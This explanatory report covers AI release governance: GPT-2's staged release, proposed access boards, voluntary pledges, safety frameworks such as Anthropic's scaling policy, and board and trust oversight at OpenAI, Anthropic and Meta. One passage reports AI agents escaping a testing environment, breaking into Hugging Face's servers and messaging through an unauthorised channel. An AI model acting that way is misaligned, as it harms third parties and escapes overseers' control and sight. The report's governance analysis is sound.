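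The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model, but took no position on whether it should have. EFF complained that a few journalists had tried the full model before its announcement while academics could not, and that OpenAI had published a list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means that a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the vendor has fixed it, and then publishes. With GPT-2, no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

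EFF also doubted that any one organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively, and wanted developers to consult a wider group of experts before making release decisions. This objection would have applied even if OpenAI had published everything on the first day. EFF also feared that companies would copy OpenAI's secrecy. Solaiman later found that closed or limited access had become more common for language models after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. The timing fits EFF's prediction, but large companies also had commercial reasons to restrict access to their models.

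The argument resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety. It said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had helped plan the release, denied that this belief played any part. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that he feared the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the motive, since it discusses spam and fake news but never mentions a sudden leap. He also said that GPT-2 foreshadowed OpenAI's later practice of releasing systems and learning from how people use them. This is true of the release from May 2019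 onwards, but OpenAI had not announced any later stages in February 2019.

Other critics in 2025 thought gradual release was not cautious enough. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Nolan that releasing systems and learning from them works best when each system differs only slightly from the last, which may not hold for OpenAI's future models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them.

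### From one company's choice to shared norms

OpenAI wanted other developers to adopt norms for publishing risky models, and in 2019 it began working on them with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups. The resulting white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (Partnership on AI, 2021), made six recommendations. It recommended that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work with colleagues and describe them in their papers. They should also report the computing power they used, which indicates how much it would cost someone else to copy the result. Research leaders should review projects for possible harm early, and praise rather than penalise staff who found problems. Conferences and journals should check whether researchers had thought seriously about consequences, and use a separate process to decide whether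 a paper was too dangerous to publish.

Conferences have some power over academics, who need publications to get jobs and grants, but much less over companies, which can announce models on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The Partnership acknowledged that research often bypasses peer review, which it called "ultimately a form of self-regulation". It concentrated on publication and left product launches largely for later work.

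In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended that companies ban harmful uses of their language model products and enforce the bans by filtering content, monitoring for unusual activity and approving applications before launch. They also recommended that companies evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, seek advice from people with varied backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and respect the workers who review a model's outputs.

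The statement was useful as a checklist, but it did not specify how bad a test result would have to be to stop a launch, or who would check that companies followed its advice. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft praised it without promising to follow it. Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also welcomed it, but said that academics and civil society needed to help write more detailed norms. He added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

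### Why Liang and colleagues wanted a board

Two weeks earlier, Liang had helped propose such a process in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), written with Bommasani and other colleagues. The paper is about foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many different tasks. At the time, developers had very different release policies. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered access through a programming interface, and Google published only papers about its largest models.

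Liang and colleagues saw two problems with each developer deciding independently, though they did not expect everyone to agree on a single policy. One careless release of a powerful model could cause serious harm, whatever the other developers did. And because nobody yet knew how severe the risks were, developers working alone would each have to discover the same harms for themselves. Commercial pressure to move quickly also led companies to invest too little in responsible development, and Liang and colleagues hoped more collaboration would help correct this.

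Keeping models closed was not their solution. No developer can foresee every use of a model that people can adapt to so many tasks, so they wanted researchers from many countries, disciplines and social groups to examine it. Yet each additional person with access might misuse the model or put it into service without safeguards. They set out four questions that would allow more options than simply open or closed:

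- **What?** A developer can let people use a model, by running tests for them, offering a programming interface or sharing the weights. It can also give them the means to build one, such as a technical paper, code, training data or computing power.
- **To whom?** Access can widen from trusted colleagues to people who answer a public call, and then to everyone.
- **When?** The developer should widen access only when it has met certain conditions, such as passing a safety test or allowing enough time for analysis.
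- **How?** The developer should maintain a release as it would maintain software, with a way for users to report faults publicly and a duty to tell users when the model changes.

With GPT-2, OpenAI had mainly varied what it published and when. Liang and colleagues paid most attention to the middle group of recipients, researchers who answer a public call, because these researchers are more varied than a developer's friends and giving them access is less risky than giving it to the whole public. The board would help choose them.

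### How the board would work

The process has five steps:

1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models available and the research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages setting out the goals of the project, the access and computing power it needs, and how the researcher will manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal and may question the researcher. The board's chairs then recommend approval, rejection or deferral.
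4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

Reviewers would judge a proposal's scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement. Liang and colleagues wanted a board that understood both the technology and its social effects. Its members would come from universities, industry and civil society, and represent a broad range of institutions and demographic groups. Liang and colleagues left open who would appoint the members. They preferred that proposals, reviews and decisions be public unless there was a compelling reason for confidentiality, but left the details to the board.

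Under the proposal, the board would decide about one researcher, one purpose and one kind of access at a time instead of starting with a general code. Norms would emerge from these decisions, much as judges develop common law. Particular cases are easier to assess than abstract ones, and the rules can change as new models appear. But early applicants would have no precedents to rely on, and later ones could learn from past cases only if the board published its reasons.

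### Toy example 3: a request to study medical advice

Suppose a developer offers its model through a programming interface and invites research on how well it works in different languages. A team in Nairobi wants to find out why the model gives more dangerous medical advice in Swahili than in English. The team could compare answers through the interface, but it also wants to trace the errors inside the model, so it asks for the weights.

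The chairs assign the proposal to a linguist, a doctor from a patients' charity and an employee of the developer. The linguist thinks it is excellent. The doctor asks what the team will do if it discovers a question that the model reliably answers with a lethal dose, and the researchers promise to warn the developer before they publish. The developer's employee worries that the weights will leak. After some negotiation, the team agrees to study them on computers that the developer controls, an arrangement Liang and colleagues suggest. The chairs recommend approval.

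If the developer accepts, the team gets access it probably could not have obtained alone, and the developer learns about a serious fault. If the developer refuses, saying that even supervised access is too risky, its refusal and the board's contrary advice would be public unless the board had agreed to keep the case confidential. The team could revise its proposal or apply to another developer, but it could not appeal.

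Meanwhile, suppose a company is about to launch a Swahili health service built on the same model. The board would have no power over the launch, even if two of its members thought the service unsafe. Patients could benefit if the study went ahead and the developer acted on the results, but neither the patients nor the board could require the study or make the developer act on it.

### Does the design centre on producers?

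The developer takes part in nearly every stage. It chooses which models to offer and suggests what researchers should study. Its representative reviews each proposal, and its managers can overrule the board. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could leave the subject out of its call or never issue one. Cohen and Suzor object to company-run panels because the company controls the agenda and can reject the advice. That objection applies here even if outsiders fill most of the seats.

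An earlier Stanford proposal, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), gave outsiders more power. It suggested that a neutral third party, possibly a "staged release board", should decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. In the 2022 version, a researcher who had embarrassed a developer would still need that developer's approval for the next project.

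The restriction to research access is an even larger gap. Liang and colleagues deliberately excluded products, as well as trials in which a developer collects feedback from users. This distinction hardly mattered for GPT-2, because anyone who downloaded the model could both study and use it. But by 2022 companies were selling access to models whose weights they kept secret. The proposed board would have had no say in OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November, although the launch affected far more people than any research project. The joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs covered products, but only developers wrote it. Neither plan gave outsiders a formal role in deciding whether a product should launch.

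Liang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They agreed that the public would be right to distrust a board dominated by developers, but thought that a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. Because participation was voluntary, the process had to offer companies benefits such as advice, help from outside researchers and relief from sole responsibility for setting release standards. A binding vote would have made the board more independent, but a developer that disliked losing votes could have left.

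They also argued that a developer that rejected the board's advice would have to do so in public, and that discussion with the reviewers might change its mind first. This could work when the developer cares about its reputation or has overlooked something. It is less convincing when the developer has a strong commercial reason to refuse, or can keep the case confidential by citing trade secrets. The citizens' board in Cambridge in 1976 could also only advise, but it advised an elected council that could stop the experiments, whereas the proposed AI board would have advised the company whose conduct was in question.

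Liang and colleagues presented their plan as a way to democratise AI, by which they meant making decisions collectively through fair procedures as well as widening access to models. The board would have been a modest advance by that standard, because it would have given more researchers access and given the outsiders on the board a voice in who received it. But the developer would have had the final say, so the decision would have been less collective than their definition required, and people affected by the model could not have contested the result.

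### Access in 2026

The board seems to have remained a proposal. In February 2023, nine months after the proposal was published, Solaiman mentioned it among efforts to discuss safer release but wrote that the field still had no standards body for the subject, or even a default organisation to convene the discussion.

In 2026 outside researchers can study open weights as closely as their computing budget allows, but they must still ask the developer of a closed model for any access beyond its public interface. The companies' voluntary testing agreements with CAISI give an academic team like the one in Nairobi no way to request access and no independent body to appeal to if a developer refuses.

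## Voluntary pledges and company safety frameworks

In July 2023, fourteen months after the proposal for a review board, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which they said they would keep until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

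Public pledges rely on reputation. A company can announce a rule for itself without waiting for a legislature, and its staff, customers and critics can then compare its conduct with the rule. If the company breaks its pledge, it loses some trust but usually no money. Pledges work only if they are specific enough for people to recognise a breach, and if people can see enough of the company's conduct to notice one.

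### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

The companies promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share information about risks with each other and governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to reward people who reported security flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

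The White House commitments ran to three pages. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises their vagueness. For example, the companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, but the text did not define success. The White House also set up no way to monitor what the companies did.

Days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that publishes technical reports and shares safety practices. Only organisations that had built and deployed a frontier model could join.

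In the next round of pledges, companies promised more detail. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none after nineteen months. All twelve companies explained how they would update their frameworks, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

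### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), includes a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

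Anthropic tests for this with questions about biology and has supported a laboratory trial. The results have been ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well may still not help a novice succeed in a laboratory. Laboratory studies would be better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

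Because of this doubt, Anthropic has applied the safeguards to the relevant models since May 2025. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the models' weights against theft.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its public models and on the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for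 going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

A report must have an external review if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also require a public or private review of all or part of any report. Reviewers see almost everything and may publish their criticism unless the review is private, but they cannot stop a release.

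"Highly capable" refers to another threshold, for models that automate AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

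Even a numerical threshold left plenty of room for judgment. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 and thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of its relevant researchers leaned against that view. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic did not name the models or publish the forecasts. No automatic halt followed, and the company said it was "evaluating the implications".

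### Do companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues checked all 16 signatories against the White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

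The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped its members, but those members also include the leading developers, which have more safety work to report.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Some of the high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full credit. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies would have wanted to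 advertise those anyway.

The scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done nothing or may have done good work in private. Companies also have a stronger case for secrecy about weight security than about most subjects, since a full description of the defences would help thieves. The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a progress report within about six months, saying what they changed.

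The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on whether their safety practices are good enough, which is a standard harder to meet than a vague promise. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
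| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no framework. xAI had one, but no procedure linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its internal safety advisory group. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' consent. These gaps are more informative than the letter grades, because each expert chose how to weigh the evidence and the institute campaigns on AI risk.

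The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of its policy, including a review of the first year. In that year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area did not design its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the added risk minimal. Without a published rule, outsiders would not have known the tests were late. But the company then extended the interval to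 six months without needing outside approval, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the pause covered both development and deployment. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

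| Subject | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Versions since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, whatever rivals do | A promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for future, more dangerous models | Required, but largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry, with a less demanding plan for Anthropic |
| Safety goals | Conditions for training and release | A public roadmap of non-binding goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
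| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, from 2024 | Regular Risk Reports that weigh overall risks against benefits |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, although that is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. Anthropic can still pause in any circumstances, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

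Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to do so. Federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve, and a RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

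Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether that argument works depends on how much influence a careful developer has. Suppose its next model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries an independent 6% risk. If the careful developer stays out, the world faces a 6% risk. If it goes ahead, the combined risk of the two models is about 8%. Going ahead reduces the total risk only if it makes the rival safer. If the careful developer's research and example cut the rival's risk to 3%, the total falls to about 5%. If competition instead makes the rival rush and raises its risk to 8%, the total is about 10%.

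According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to restore the pause.

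A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set a company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. The company can reply that it always called the policy a living document and announced the change openly before reaching the higher safety levels. But anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an engineer choosing an employer or an official deciding whether a law was needed, had relied on something Anthropic could cancel.

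Anthropic has since delayed training without a binding promise to do so. It announced the delay in November, weeks after METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's shares rose nearly 16% that day, so the delay evidently did not drive investors away.

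Anthropic has also met one of its new public goals almost three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated method for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The company compared this method with the work of the outsiders it pays to do the same task, and judged the result itself.

Even Amodei has written that self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The article also reports that he presented his company's latest measures as experiments instead of permanent commitments.

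### Who is missing from the table

A company could keep every voluntary pledge and still leave out the people its models affect. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, raised this objection soon after the Frontier Model Forum began in 2023. In Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, she disputed the idea that the people who build models understand their harms best. She compared relying on developers to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change, since their incentives favour other goals.

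She wanted an independent body that included governments, civil society, developers, companies that build products on the models, and representatives from around the world. It would not depend on the goodwill of the developers' chief executives. Her example was the Oversight Board, a panel of about 20 people who review content decisions at Meta. The board's decisions are enforceable, and a trust pays its members, so Meta does not control the money. The members are paid well, so people who could not afford to volunteer can serve.

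Chowdhury also thought companies would concentrate on harms that put off their customers, and that a public body should ask what would make people's lives better. The frameworks partly support her view, though they focus more on catastrophes than on harms that put off customers. In METR's comparison, the most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination among the risks, and most of the other frameworks don't cover people who lose a job or a loan because of a biased model. Anthropic says other harms are covered by separate policies, which it also writes itself.

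Under Anthropic's current policy, employees can comment on Risk Reports, and at least 200 of them see the unredacted text. Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers with the trust's approval, and they must be experts without a financial interest in the company. These criteria are sensible for judging a technical argument, but the people who would bear the risk can read only the public report and have no formal way to challenge a release.

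Defenders of the Forum could say that developers needed somewhere to compare dangerous findings before admitting others. Chowdhury herself agreed that companies needed a safe space to share practices, and called any collaborative organisation a step in the right direction. She hoped the Forum would quickly open up to governments and civil society, but the next members were two more companies, Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024.

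### How others can use a published promise

The best defence of voluntary promises is that other people can build on them. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which outsiders can observe what an organisation does, and a competent body can make it justify itself and impose consequences. A published framework supplies some of the information that others need before they can demand justification or impose consequences.

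Researchers have already used it in this way. Wang and colleagues scored companies against a list of commitments they had signed. METR used the policy's definition of doubling to dispute Anthropic's account of its own acceleration. Critics could show exactly what the company had removed in February because the old versions were public.

Competitors can also copy a promise. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require developers to publish such documents. Legislators could draw on the two years companies had already spent finding out which safeguards were practical.

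Courts could also use these promises. In a negligence case, a judge or jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can consider what other companies in the industry do and what the developer's own policy required. American regulators can treat a false public claim about safety as deceptive. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus included a statement that it had crossed its research threshold.

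This possibility gives companies a reason to promise less. A judge can do little to enforce a company's statement that it will "strive" or "aim" to do something, so lawyers who expect a lawsuit will prefer those words. Anthropic already separates its aspirations from its legal duties. It addresses the new laws in a separate compliance framework and describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

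## Boards, trusts and staff as checks inside companies

A company that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Some companies have therefore given part of their power to people who do not share in the profits. A nonprofit board controls OpenAI, a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and Meta accepts rulings from an outside panel on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Employees can also act as a check, because they often see dangers first. How well these checks protect the public depends on whether anyone can halt a release and whether outsiders can make the company reconsider one.

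### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board. Legally, the directors could dismiss any executive and stop any release.

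On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many employees also held shares they hoped to sell soon. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, left the board. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that he regained his board seat in March 2024.

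Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that governments should regulate AI companies, because self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Their experience on OpenAI's board supports this argument. The board had full legal authority to fire Altman, but the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computing power, and both the staff and Microsoft were ready to follow him. A sceptic could answer that the board failed because it prepared poorly, since it never gave the staff a detailed explanation for the firing.

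The episode is weaker evidence about releases, because a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner also complained in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. That complaint is more relevant here because a board cannot stop a release it has not been told about.

### OpenAI since the 2025 reorganisation

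In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but is not allowed to serve as a director of the company.

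Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, found the testimony encouraging but noted that outsiders know little about when and why the committee stepped in.

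The coalition also doubted that the committee could supervise such a large company. Its members are part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported a more basic criticism, that the boards of the Foundation and the company were virtually identical. Directors who sit on both boards largely supervise themselves. The memorandum required that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, whose government experience includes work at CAISI, to its board and to the committee, but he has no vote on the company's board.

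The hardest test of these checks so far came before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its AI agents, running on experimental models, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it had the authority to ask. But part-time directors are unlikely to discover a problem in a test that the company's own engineers have misread.

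The memorandum gives outsiders no way to bring a complaint to the committee. It does give the attorney general 21 days' notice of certain changes to the nonprofit's control and the right to take disputes to court. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that in November the attorney general sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. People harmed by a model can sue under ordinary law, but only after the harm, and a court is unlikely to tell them why the committee allowed the model's release.

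### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think that was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company therefore created a new kind of shareholder, a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

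Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year-long search. They included Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust could at first elect one of the board's five directors, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, which now has seven members, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

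When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it divided the votes among five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* set out the arrangement:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
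| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive or halt a release. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to act, or replace them with others who would. That could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Anthropic says it does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trust can order outside reviews under the safety policy, and Anthropic must notify it of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

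Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must balance the public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, even on safety. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Other developers promised board committees in the White House accord of September 2026.

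Under Anthropic's original design, the trustees could agree with the board or the other shareholders to change the trust. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an untested experiment. If that rule still applies and the founders' special votes count towards it, the other shareholders could not reach even half of the votes without the founders. The founders could then protect the trust from investors who wanted higher profits, but their support would also matter most to anyone trying to weaken it.

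Anthropic describes no procedure for members of the public to ask the trustees to look into a decision. The trustees must consider the people the company's conduct affects, but they decide for themselves what those people need.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears complaints from the public. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the company and then to the board, which selects its cases. The board's ruling on the post binds Meta. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's wider policies, and Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but can reject them.

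Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to create similar bodies. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has at least partly adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations. That percentage may overstate the board's influence, because a company can most easily accept the recommendations that require the least change. The board has also decided few cases for services with billions of users, averaging about three a month since its first rulings in January 2021. Most people who appeal can at best hope that the board rules on a similar case.

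Meta committed $130 million in 2019 to the trust that funds the board, and added $150 million in 2022. The board will eventually need more, and Meta will decide whether to provide it.

The board has no authority over product launches, and Meta can change its general policies without the board's permission. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Months later, when the changes were already in force, the board said Meta had announced them hastily.

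Yoshino and Lemos argue that laws are necessary but slow, so companies also need an independent body that can respond quickly. It would have three features:

- **Independent, representative members.** They would come from many regions and cultures, serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. The company could not withdraw their funding, and some of their decisions would bind it.
- **Standards the company cannot change for convenience.** These could be its own published commitments or, as with the Oversight Board, international human rights law.
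- **Published decisions with reasons.** The company would have to answer in public, even when it rejected advice.

Anthropic's trust falls short of this. Yoshino and Lemos praise it as innovative but complain that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve short terms, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override the trust. They also cite Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, who objects that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude has no means of enforcement and gives users no rights.

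Their design would suit decisions that can be reversed better than decisions to release a model. A content board can order a company to restore a post months after its removal, with little harm beyond the delay. An AI board could similarly hear from a researcher whom a developer had refused access, such as the imaginary team in Nairobi, or a customer whose account it had closed. But a ruling would come too late if the developer had already published a dangerous model's weights. To control releases, the board would need to review models beforehand, with technical staff and a deadline. Yoshino and Lemos want binding decisions and a remit that can adapt, but they do not explain how such reviews would work.

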